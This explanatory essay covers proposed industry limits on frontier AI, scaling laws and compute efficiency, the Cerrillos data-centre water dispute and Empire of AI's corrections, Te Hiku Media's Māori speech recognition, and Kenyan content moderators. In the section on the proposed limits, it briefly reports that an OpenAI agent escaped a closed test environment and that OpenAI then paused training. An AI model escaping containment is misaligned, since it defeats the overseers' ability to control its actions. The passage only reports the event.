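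Both companies have also published figures they used to keep private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* admits that the world can't see what is happening inside AI labs, and reports how much of the company's research AI now does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. In November Pachocki published a measure of OpenAI's progress going back several years. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepted that this would help competitors but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

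### The limits proposed in late 2026

Pachocki published those figures as part of a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

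The companies suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. A better model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls from about 2.1 to 1.4 in this example.

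Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days later with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Labs measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A lab that had reached the limit could hold its loss steady and use its computers for more reinforcement learning instead.

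Perplexity has another problem as a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Language models overtook humans at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still bad at most jobs, so the labs would need some other test to decide which perplexity was too low. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is closer to the real worry but much harder to measure.

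OpenAI's conduct in September makes its proposal somewhat more credible. OpenAI says that after one of its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The pause also shows that a lab can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals to agree. Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, will accept the evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That position is reasonable for a company that fears being overtaken, but a company that did not expect to have to slow down would say the same.

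Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A limit on everyone's progress would also tend to protect whichever company was in the lead. Amodei answers that voluntary steps are only a beginning. In his November essay he asks Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on self-improvement, and says companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

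Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, but to enforce a limit they would need to be able to publish the evidence that a lab had broken it. When METR worked at Anthropic, its agreement let the company remove confidential material from the published report.

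## Was building ever larger models a choice?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would restrain the growth in model size, which OpenAI did much to start. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that this growth was a decision. In her account, OpenAI's leaders adopted scaling as a doctrine and rivals copied them, so less demanding kinds of AI lost funding and researchers. The companies answer that they discovered bigger models work better and acted on it. Much of the cost of the data centres was avoidable if Hao is right, but if the companies are, anyone who wanted AI this capable would have had to pay it.

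### Belief before measurement

OpenAI's founders believed in scaling before they had measured its effects. In *AI's Scale*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) quotes Altman recalling a "religious" level of belief that deep learning would keep improving as it grew. They had one striking result as evidence. In 2012, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues achieved an image-recognition error rate 40 percent below that of the best conventional rival, using two graphics chips in a bedroom. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three, concluded that earlier neural networks had failed mainly because they were too small.

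Hao says the leaders bet on larger models for different reasons. In IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, she describes Sutskever as an absolutist who thought a large enough network would develop humanlike intelligence, Altman as an entrepreneur who saw growth as the quickest way to dominate, and Greg Brockman as the engineer who made it happen. In a passage Newfield quotes, she also says she thinks the method suited the industry because training neural networks "affords the greatest competitive advantage to players with the most data". Dessewffy reads her as saying that scaling began as a series of decisions that gradually became constraints. For example, a company that has promised investors a better model every year can't easily stop scaling.

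This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders committed before they knew the answer. It doesn't show that they were wrong, since scientists often back a hunch and test it later. OpenAI also wasn't the only company that could have found the pattern. In 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors fell predictably as data and models grew.

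### What ten times the compute buys

OpenAI published its own measurements in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which Dario Amodei co-wrote. The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They found that if a lab divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of minus 0.05.

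10^−0.05 is about 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 percent. The table applies this to a model with an invented cost and starting loss.

| Cost of training | Loss | Improvement on the previous model | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | | |
| $10 million | 2.67 | 0.33 | $9 million |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 0.29 | $90 million |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 0.26 | $900 million |

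Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and achieves slightly less. To halve the loss, a lab would need about a million times the compute. Altman made much the same point cheerfully in 2025, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it. MacKenzie points out that a logarithmic relationship means diminishing returns.

An 11 percent improvement can still matter, because the loss is an average over single fragments and useful answers are long. When the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.67, the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability about 1.4 times as high. These gains multiply, so the model becomes nearly 700 times as likely to produce a whole passage of twenty fragments. One wrong step can ruin a proof or a program, so small gains at each step may determine whether the model can finish it.

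Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss made models better at real tasks. They also expected the trend to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict language perfectly. So in 2020 the labs knew roughly what loss they would get for their money, but not what a model with that loss could do. The abilities of 2026 models suggest that the gamble succeeded, at least technically.

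Labs could use the scaling law to estimate what a lower loss would cost, but they still had to decide whether to pay for it. According to estimates that MacKenzie cites, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, or about tenfold every year and a half. He suggests that companies pay for this growth because they expect the best model to take most of the market, even if it is only slightly better, and because some hope that a small improvement will suddenly produce AGI.

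### The correction of 2022

Part of the original advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model more than five times larger but use only about twice as much text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. By early 2022 several companies had built models with between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and had trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text).

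Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models. They found that a lab should increase the model and the text in equal proportion. The earlier team had mostly used very small models. It had also used the same training schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule of their own. Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens:

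Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The next term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the last is the error added by limited training text. To check the result, the team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. The formula gives these rounded figures for the two models.

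| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurt its performance a little, but training on more text improved it by more. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and cost much less to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, questions the formula's exact numbers and how certain they are, so the differences in the table are only approximate.

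This episode weakens the claim that the companies simply followed the evidence. For about two years they followed a rule drawn from small experiments, and DeepMind made Gopher roughly four times too large for its compute budget. But the episode gives Hao only limited support, because Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to use the same compute better and did not show that a lab could match the result with much less. Their advice also increased the demand for text, so Hao's complaint that companies copy everything they can find becomes more pressing.

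### How the recipe changed

By 2025 the labs were no longer relying mainly on bigger models and more text. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, such as reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found that on some benchmarks "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were as large an advance as the transformer.

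Even Sutskever no longer holds the simplest form of the doctrine. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that he calls data "the fossil fuel of AI", because there is only one internet to copy, and has said "We need to go back to the age of research". His change of mind supports Hao's view that there was more than one way to make progress. But the newer methods also need a great deal of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem many times, and a model that reasons for longer needs more compute each time someone uses it. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-5.

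Researchers have also found ways to train models with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so that each year a lab could do the same work with roughly a third of the compute it had needed the year before. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range for the halving time of two to 22 months, or an annual efficiency gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper that the estimate leaves out improvements from the later stages of training.

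Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold coming from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed, and finds an annual gain of only about 1.6-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later models match an ability that an earlier model had. A reader replied that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Grok 3, account for most of that result.

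If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, a lab willing to stay three years behind could build its models with about one twenty-seventh of the compute. The labs have mostly chosen to use these gains to build more capable models instead.

It is less clear that a small lab could have taken a cheap route from the start. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models one at a time to find out where efficiency gains came from. Other researchers had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. Most of the rest seems to have come from improvements that help more as compute grows, above all the transformer. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the older design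 they tested to reach a modest loss, and one twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss.

This is the best technical evidence against Hao, because it suggests that clever ideas alone would not have taken a poor lab very far. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for giant models are extrapolations. The experiments also studied ideas that the industry had kept, and a rich industry tends to keep ideas that work well on large computers. An approach that might have suited small labs could have disappeared years earlier for lack of interest.

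### Cheaper rivals from China

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a model built with far fewer resources than its American rivals used. Chinese companies have since stayed close behind the leaders with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

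These models show that much of the leaders' spending buys a short head start. A society that could wait half a year for each advance might avoid much of the cost, if somebody else still went first. Followers know which methods have worked, and they can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Their models therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had built the expensive one.

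The Chinese companies are still pursuing scale too. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, relies on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If it lost them entirely, it would expect a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. Moonshot has less compute than OpenAI and gets more out of it, but it would gladly use more.

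### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Hao's favourite alternative, from Te Hiku Media, does leave that path. Te Hiku is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, with recordings of Māori speakers going back to 1990. It wanted software to transcribe them so that learners could follow the speech of their elders. To train the software, the station needed recordings with matching text, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the archive. Many learners could read aloud, so Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered the sounds of the language and offered a $5,000 prize to the group that recorded the most.

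About 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, Hao reported in the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Te Hiku added the recordings to a free model from the Mozilla Foundation, and its first system reached 86 percent accuracy. Contributors still own their recordings, and the station's licence forbids anyone to use its tools for surveillance or discrimination, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

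*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the station later increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and switched to a newer design from Nvidia. The system's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. The model has 120 million parameters, while the large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, have 1.55 billion, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues). *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's accuracy is 92 percent, better than similar attempts by large technology companies.

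Outsiders can't fully check these results, because Te Hiku's staff measured the error rate on their own test recordings and keep the recordings private to protect the community's control of them. The system did worse on FLEURS, a public test, as it got better at understanding elders. Duncan and colleagues have a good explanation for this, which is that FLEURS uses translated Wikipedia sentences read by only four people, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly.

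Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio, of which 1,381 were in Māori. Te Hiku's 5,000 hours include some English but probably still contain more Māori than Whisper's. The station's success is therefore consistent with the scaling laws, since its system improved with more data and a better design. It shows that a small model can do well when its data closely fits the job. A specialist in Maltese told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese on the internet is bad machine translation, so a developer who collects all of it ends up with a worse system than one who selects carefully.

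Te Hiku's control over its system also changed what counted as success. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". One new version made fewer errors overall, so a team that looked only at the average error would have thought it was better. But it began to spell words as these speakers pronounced them, which turned the word for "forward" into nonsense. The language specialists refused to release it until the engineers had fixed this, partly by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety.

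Other communities may find the project hard to copy. Te Hiku had public funding, a half-price computer and free software from richer organisations. Māori also resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, and it has far more speakers than most Indigenous languages. The Makah of the Pacific Northwest, whose language has about a dozen speakers left, can't collect 310 hours of recordings in ten days. But Te Hiku's data can help with related languages. A researcher in the Cook Islands built on it and reached about 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

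### What small systems can replace

Hao's other main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program. She told Scientific American that it needed only a "relatively modest number of computer chips". AlphaFold and the Māori recogniser each do one job that their makers could describe in advance. Their makers also had suitable training data and a way to check whether the answers were right. Many valuable jobs are like this, including transcription, spotting tumours in scans and forecasting the weather. For such jobs, a hospital or a radio station may well be better off with a small system that it controls.

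Small systems can't replace a general model when nobody knows beforehand what the user will ask, and none has matched the range of the model that made progress on hundreds of mathematical problems in 2026. Hao is right that much of the good people hope for from AI does not require giant models. But her alternatives would mean giving up some things that giant models can do, and she would have a stronger case if she said that the loss was worth accepting.

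AlphaFold also complicates Hao's claim that scaling deprived other research of resources, because DeepMind developed it with Google's money while the industry was turning to large language models. Tech Won't Save Us' *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, an interview with Hao, refers to "the loss of valuable research into more inventive AI systems". That loss may well have happened, but there are no results to compare from research that nobody did.

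### What would show that another path was open

A method that needed less compute to reach the same abilities would probably show up as a better exponent. If loss fell with compute to the power of minus 0.1 instead of minus 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by 21 percent, and a lab could halve it with about a thousand times the compute instead of a million. Researchers could look for such a method without a giant data centre, because Gundlach and colleagues saw the transformer's advantage grow even among very small models. It could also save the big labs billions, so they are unlikely to have ignored a cheaper way to build what they already sell.

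AI companies have much less reason to look for systems that would be useful but hard to sell, or that would work best if run by a radio station. To find out what has been missed, a government could split the budget for one frontier model among a hundred independent groups and compare what the groups build. Proof that OpenAI had closed off such work would have to come from its records, which might show that its leaders cancelled promising projects to free chips for the next GPT, or from researchers who could no longer get funding for methods that were still improving.

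Evidence of what other companies did before they had to respond to OpenAI would also help show how much depended on its leaders. Google would probably have built larger models anyway, because its researchers could measure the same trends. But it held its chatbots back until ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI's decisions had more effect on how fast companies scaled up than on whether they did.

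## How much water data centres use, and the corrected figures in Empire of AI

Training larger models takes more data centres, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many cool their equipment with water, which absorbs the heat and flows to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Molly Taft explains in a WIRED article republished by Undark that many companies use drinking water because salty water corrodes machinery, and that cooling with less water generally takes more electricity.

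Hao's main example in *Empire of AI* is a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in the south-west of Santiago, Chile. She got one figure for the project wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### The thousandfold error

MOSACAT, a residents' group that campaigns over water, read Google's application to Chile's environmental regulator and found that the data centre could draw 169 litres of water a second. At that rate, it would use 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao compared this with the water that people in Cerrillos used at home in 2019, which she gave as 5,097,946 litres. The first figure is 1,045 times the second, so she wrote that the data centre could use over a thousand times as much water as the whole population.

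Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., noticed that the residents' figure was impossibly low. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) divided it by 365 days and 88,000 people and got about 0.16 litres per person a day, when an adult needs at least 2 litres just to drink. He suspected the water utility had counted in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. In that case each resident used about 159 litres a day, close to the Chilean average of 170 to 180.

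The same chapter contained another sign that the Cerrillos figure was wrong. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Uruguay would use as much water as 55,000 people, but her figure for Cerrillos implied that a single data centre would use as much as 88 million people, more than four times the population of Chile.

Hao and Masley discussed the error in the comments under his post. Hao said the figure came from the utility's response to a freedom-of-information request. She had found it strange, and her Chilean collaborator had asked the utility whether it had mixed up its units, but got no reply. Chilean journalists and organisations then told them the figure was right, but this was not independent confirmation if they had relied on the same response. Hao says the response gave its figures in litres. In the passage she posted, however, the word "litres" appears only where the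 utility repeats the original question, above a table of numbers without units.

On 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. With the right units, the residents of Cerrillos used 5,097,946,720 litres, and the data centre could use 1.045 times as much. The book now says the data centre could use more water in a year than everyone in Cerrillos. Masley praised Hao for the change. Hao had already repeated the thousandfold claim in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

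### Whether the new comparison is fair

Google's 169 litres a second was a maximum. Masley thinks the data centre would have used about a fifth of it, because Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw the same amount and used about 20 percent of it over a year. One site is weak evidence of how much water another would use on a different continent. Hao refuses to lower the figure because researchers don't agree on how much to lower it by, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to let three existing data centres use 48 percent more water.

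Those are good reasons to print the maximum, but Hao should also tell readers that the figure is a maximum. The data centre would use as much water as her corrected sentence says only if it drew its maximum all year, including on cold winter nights. Data centres rarely come close to this. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that their peak demand is between three and more than 30 times their average. For a site in Wisconsin, Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons on the peak day and expected to use an average of 23,000 gallons a day. If Google's figure was a peak of the same kind, average use would have been between a third and a thirtieth of it.

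Masley's arithmetic also needs correcting. He rounds his estimate up to a million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day, then gives the yearly total as 1.767 billion litres, when it should be 1.387 billion. He also compares the data centre with the whole local water system, which serves about 650,000 people as well as businesses and supplied 54.1 billion litres in 2019. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

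| Assumed water use | Litres a year | Compared with homes in Cerrillos | Compared with the whole water system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| Masley's yearly total as published | 1.77 billion | 35% | 3.3% |
| Masley's daily figure times 365 | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| One-fifth of the maximum | 1.07 billion | 21% | 2.0% |

Masley says Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500. He got that figure by multiplying an error he proved, a factor of 1,000, by his estimate of how far below the maximum Google's water use would have been.

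Neither comparison describes the strain on the water supply very well, because the data centre was not going to buy its water from the utility. Google planned to pump groundwater from three wells on the site, according to the ruling of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that heard the case. The wells would have drawn on the Santiago Central aquifer, which supplies a large part of the city's population, so how much more water the aquifer could lose matters more than how many households would use the same amount. In 2019 Chile's water authority stopped granting new rights to pump from the aquifer because existing rights already exceeded what it could sustainably provide, but Google's Chilean company had older rights and moved them to Cerrillos.

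### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's other correction concerns a global forecast. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. They had actually forecast that AI would withdraw that much (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres).

Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. A power station may take in a lot of river water to cool its steam and return most of it. The Riverside researchers counted the water used to generate electricity for AI, so their withdrawal figure was far larger than their consumption figure of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres (about 100 to 158 billion gallons). Hao had therefore overstated consumption about elevenfold.

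She had also placed the forecast right after a sentence emphasising that data centres often need drinking water. Masley calculates that only about 3 percent of the total would be drinking water used at data centres. The corrected passage replaces "consume" with "use", describes the water as "predominantly fresh", and explains that some of it goes to generating electricity. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centres' water use, would leave out the water used by power stations. He told Taft that people don't usually count it for other industries.

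The distinction between withdrawal and consumption weakens Hao's global figure but helps her case in Cerrillos. Most of the water used in homes goes down the drain, and a city can treat it and return it to a river. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* puts the share that evaporates at 5 to 15 percent for homes and 70 to 90 percent for data centres. If these American figures held in Cerrillos, a data centre using a fifth of its maximum would consume 0.75 to 0.96 billion litres a year, while the residents would consume 0.25 to 0.76 billion. So even on Masley's estimate, the data centre might consume between one and nearly four times as much water as all the residents. This comparison is rough, since people in dry cities lose more water to their gardens.

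### What happened to the project

Google's own model predicted that its project would lower water levels in nearby wells by 60 centimetres, and on 31 January 2020 the water authority said it could not rule out significant harm. The environmental regulator asked it to clarify on 4 February. Three days later the authority replied that the project would apparently make no difference, because the previous holders of the water rights had probably been using them anyway. Its evidence was that since 2007 nobody had paid the fee for leaving those rights unused. The regional environmental commission approved the project on 24 February.

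The municipality and a group of residents went to court. In February 2022 Google proposed cooling the building with air instead, and the municipality and all but one of the residents dropped their cases. The remaining resident won part of her case in February 2024. The court found that Google and the authorities had not properly ruled out damage to the aquifer, though it did not find that the data centre would cause any. It ordered them to reassess the effect with climate change in mind.

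heise online's *Potential environmental impact* reported that Google gave up its permit later that year and said it would start the approval process from scratch. Google returned with an air-cooled design, but on 16 October 2026 the regulator decided that this version did not need an environmental assessment. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) describes a $200 million project with 63 cooling units that use no water and 44 backup diesel generators. The site would store about 696 tonnes of diesel. Until January 2026, Chile required an assessment for storing more than 80 tonnes of flammable material, but it has since raised the threshold to 1,000 tonnes.

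The generators can produce 120 megawatts, and power stations above 3 megawatts normally need an assessment. The regulator exempted them because they would run only as backup. MOSACAT objects that the owner, site and budget are unchanged, and that Google should not be able to avoid an assessment through a simple inquiry to the regulator. Roa Núñez (2026) reported in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* that civil society groups had already asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August to demand that Chile explain its changes to regulations. The groups say the government of Gabriel Boric tailored the changes to data centres.

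In November MOSACAT warned the regional council's environment committee of noise, local heating, heavy use of water and electricity, and diesel leaking into the aquifer, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The complaint about water use is much weaker now that the cooling system uses none, but an assessment would normally examine the other objections. They also matter beyond Cerrillos, because Chile has 36 data centres in operation and 34 more planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026).

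### Pipes, power and local bills

Critics and defenders of data centres often argue about annual water use, and the totals usually support the defenders. Masley cites an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, would use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12 percent of the county's water. The county's golf courses use about 30 times as much. He says he has found nowhere in the United States where a data centre's normal operation has made it harder for people to get water.

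A data centre that uses a small share of the annual total can still be a large burden on the hottest day of the year, when it needs the most cooling and residents also need more water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of American data centres and public water systems, finds that the main strain comes from this peak and falls on the few communities that host the buildings. Pipes, pumps and treatment plants have to be big enough for the peak, even if they are half idle for the rest of the year. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, data centres could need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new capacity, compared with New York City's average total supply of about a billion. The new capacity would cost $7 billion to $58 billion, and a small town's water system might not be able to afford its share.

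Annual comparisons also don't show where the water comes from. Hao reports that Microsoft's data centres in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons, or 6 percent of the district's water, in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley replies that 14 acres of corn need as much, but Iowa's corn grows mostly on rain rather than the district's water.

Air cooling eases the strain on the water system but increases demand for electricity. If the Cerrillos site drew as much power as its backup generators can supply, it would use about 2 percent as much electricity as New York City, though backup capacity is only a rough guide to normal use. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* recommends planning water and power together, so that data centres use more water when electricity is scarce and more electricity when water is scarce. It also recommends that companies report their peak water use. Companies and governments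 have often kept basic figures secret. In Uruguay, a researcher had to sue the environment ministry to learn how much water Google's data centre would need.

A large new data centre can lower or raise other customers' electricity bills. It can lower them by sharing the cost of existing lines and power stations. But if the utility has to build new ones and the data centre pays too little towards them, other customers make up the difference. If $100 million of an upgrade's cost were left unpaid and split among 100,000 households, each would pay $1,000.

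Tax revenue could offset some of these costs. Masley says data centres in Maricopa County bring in 50 times as much tax per gallon of water as golf courses do. But one of his readers pointed out that 36 US states give data centres tax exemptions, often large ones, so a community may get much less than it could have asked for.

### How much of the chapter depended on the number

The thousandfold figure implied that the data centre in Cerrillos would use as much water as 88 million people, which would threaten any city. Readers would not need to know about permits or aquifers to see why residents opposed it. Without that figure, Hao can't claim from the numbers alone that Google was about to take the town's water. She can still argue, more narrowly, that the company wanted to pump a substantial amount from a heavily strained aquifer during a long drought.

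The residents' case did not depend on the incorrect figure. MOSACAT started from the 169 litres a second in Google's own application, which was correct as a maximum. The court based its ruling on the state of the aquifer and on gaps in the assessment, and did not compare the data centre with household use. The Santiago Central aquifer is already short of water, and Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Taft that data centres' water use will be "a big problem" in such places, though it is not a nationwide crisis in America.

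Hao's colonial reading of the project depends on more than water. The October 2026 decision gives her better evidence about who decides than the original figure did, because residents won a new assessment in court and then lost it through a rule change. But Chile's own government made that change, and pressure from residents had already helped persuade Google to stop using the water. Neither version of her sentence about the water shows what Cerrillos would have gained in return.

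## The people who label data and filter content

Unlike the residents of Cerrillos, who could go to court over a building in their own town, people who label data for an AI company often work on another continent. They usually work for a contractor and may not know whose model they are helping to train. The best-known evidence that AI companies exploit them comes from Nairobi, where OpenAI had a short contract, and from Venezuela, where labelling firms recruited while the economy was collapsing.

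### Where people enter the process

The simplest data work is labelling examples. To teach a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians, a worker outlines each one in a frame of video. The model learns by predicting these outlines, much as a language model learns by predicting text. Car makers wanted at least 99 percent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández. Scale AI, one of the leading labelling companies, typically had a second worker review the first one's labels. For some tasks its software produced the labels and people only corrected them.

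To teach a chatbot to answer questions rather than just continue text, workers write sample questions, such as how to appeal against a parking fine, along with good answers. Other workers then rank several of the chatbot's own answers, which provides the ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ranking is usually easier than writing, since most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier even if they couldn't have written either.

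Filtering is a separate job. Workers read passages of text and label what kind of harmful material each contains and how graphic it is. The lab uses these labels to train another model, called a classifier, to recognise similar text. The classifier can block a chatbot's answer before the user sees it and help remove harmful passages from the training data for later models. But somebody has to read such material first, because the classifier needs examples of what to block.

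### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text for such a filter to Sama, a self-described "ethical AI" company based in San Francisco with offices in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) described the work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

About three dozen people worked in three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet. Hao says OpenAI also prompted its own models to generate such text and had the Kenyan workers sort the results. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words. At 250 passages, they would have had about two minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70, or nearly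 eight minutes each.

Some passages were hard to classify however long a worker spent on them. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a rape victim later seemed to take part willingly. Perrigo found no reply in the document.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior ones who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Sama gave a pay range of $1.46 to $3.74 without saying which jobs paid the most, and said the fee also had to cover buildings, benefits and supervisors. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, put the pay at about $1 an hour. OpenAI told TheWrap's reporter that it believed it was paying the contractors $12.50 an hour, but that was Sama's fee.

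All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst, told TheWrap about insomnia, depression and the breakdown of his marriage. Perrigo's interviewees said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests to see a counsellor alone. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

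Former workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament. According to *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a Guardian report, they said that 51 moderators worked on the OpenAI account and that Sama had not adequately warned them about what they would read. These accounts are good evidence that the work seriously hurt several people, but they don't show how many of the 51 it hurt.

Sama's contract with OpenAI ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began collecting images for a separate OpenAI project and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Sama said it cancelled all its work for the company because OpenAI had sent extra instructions that covered illegal material. But four employees said managers told them the reason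 was that TIME had just published an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

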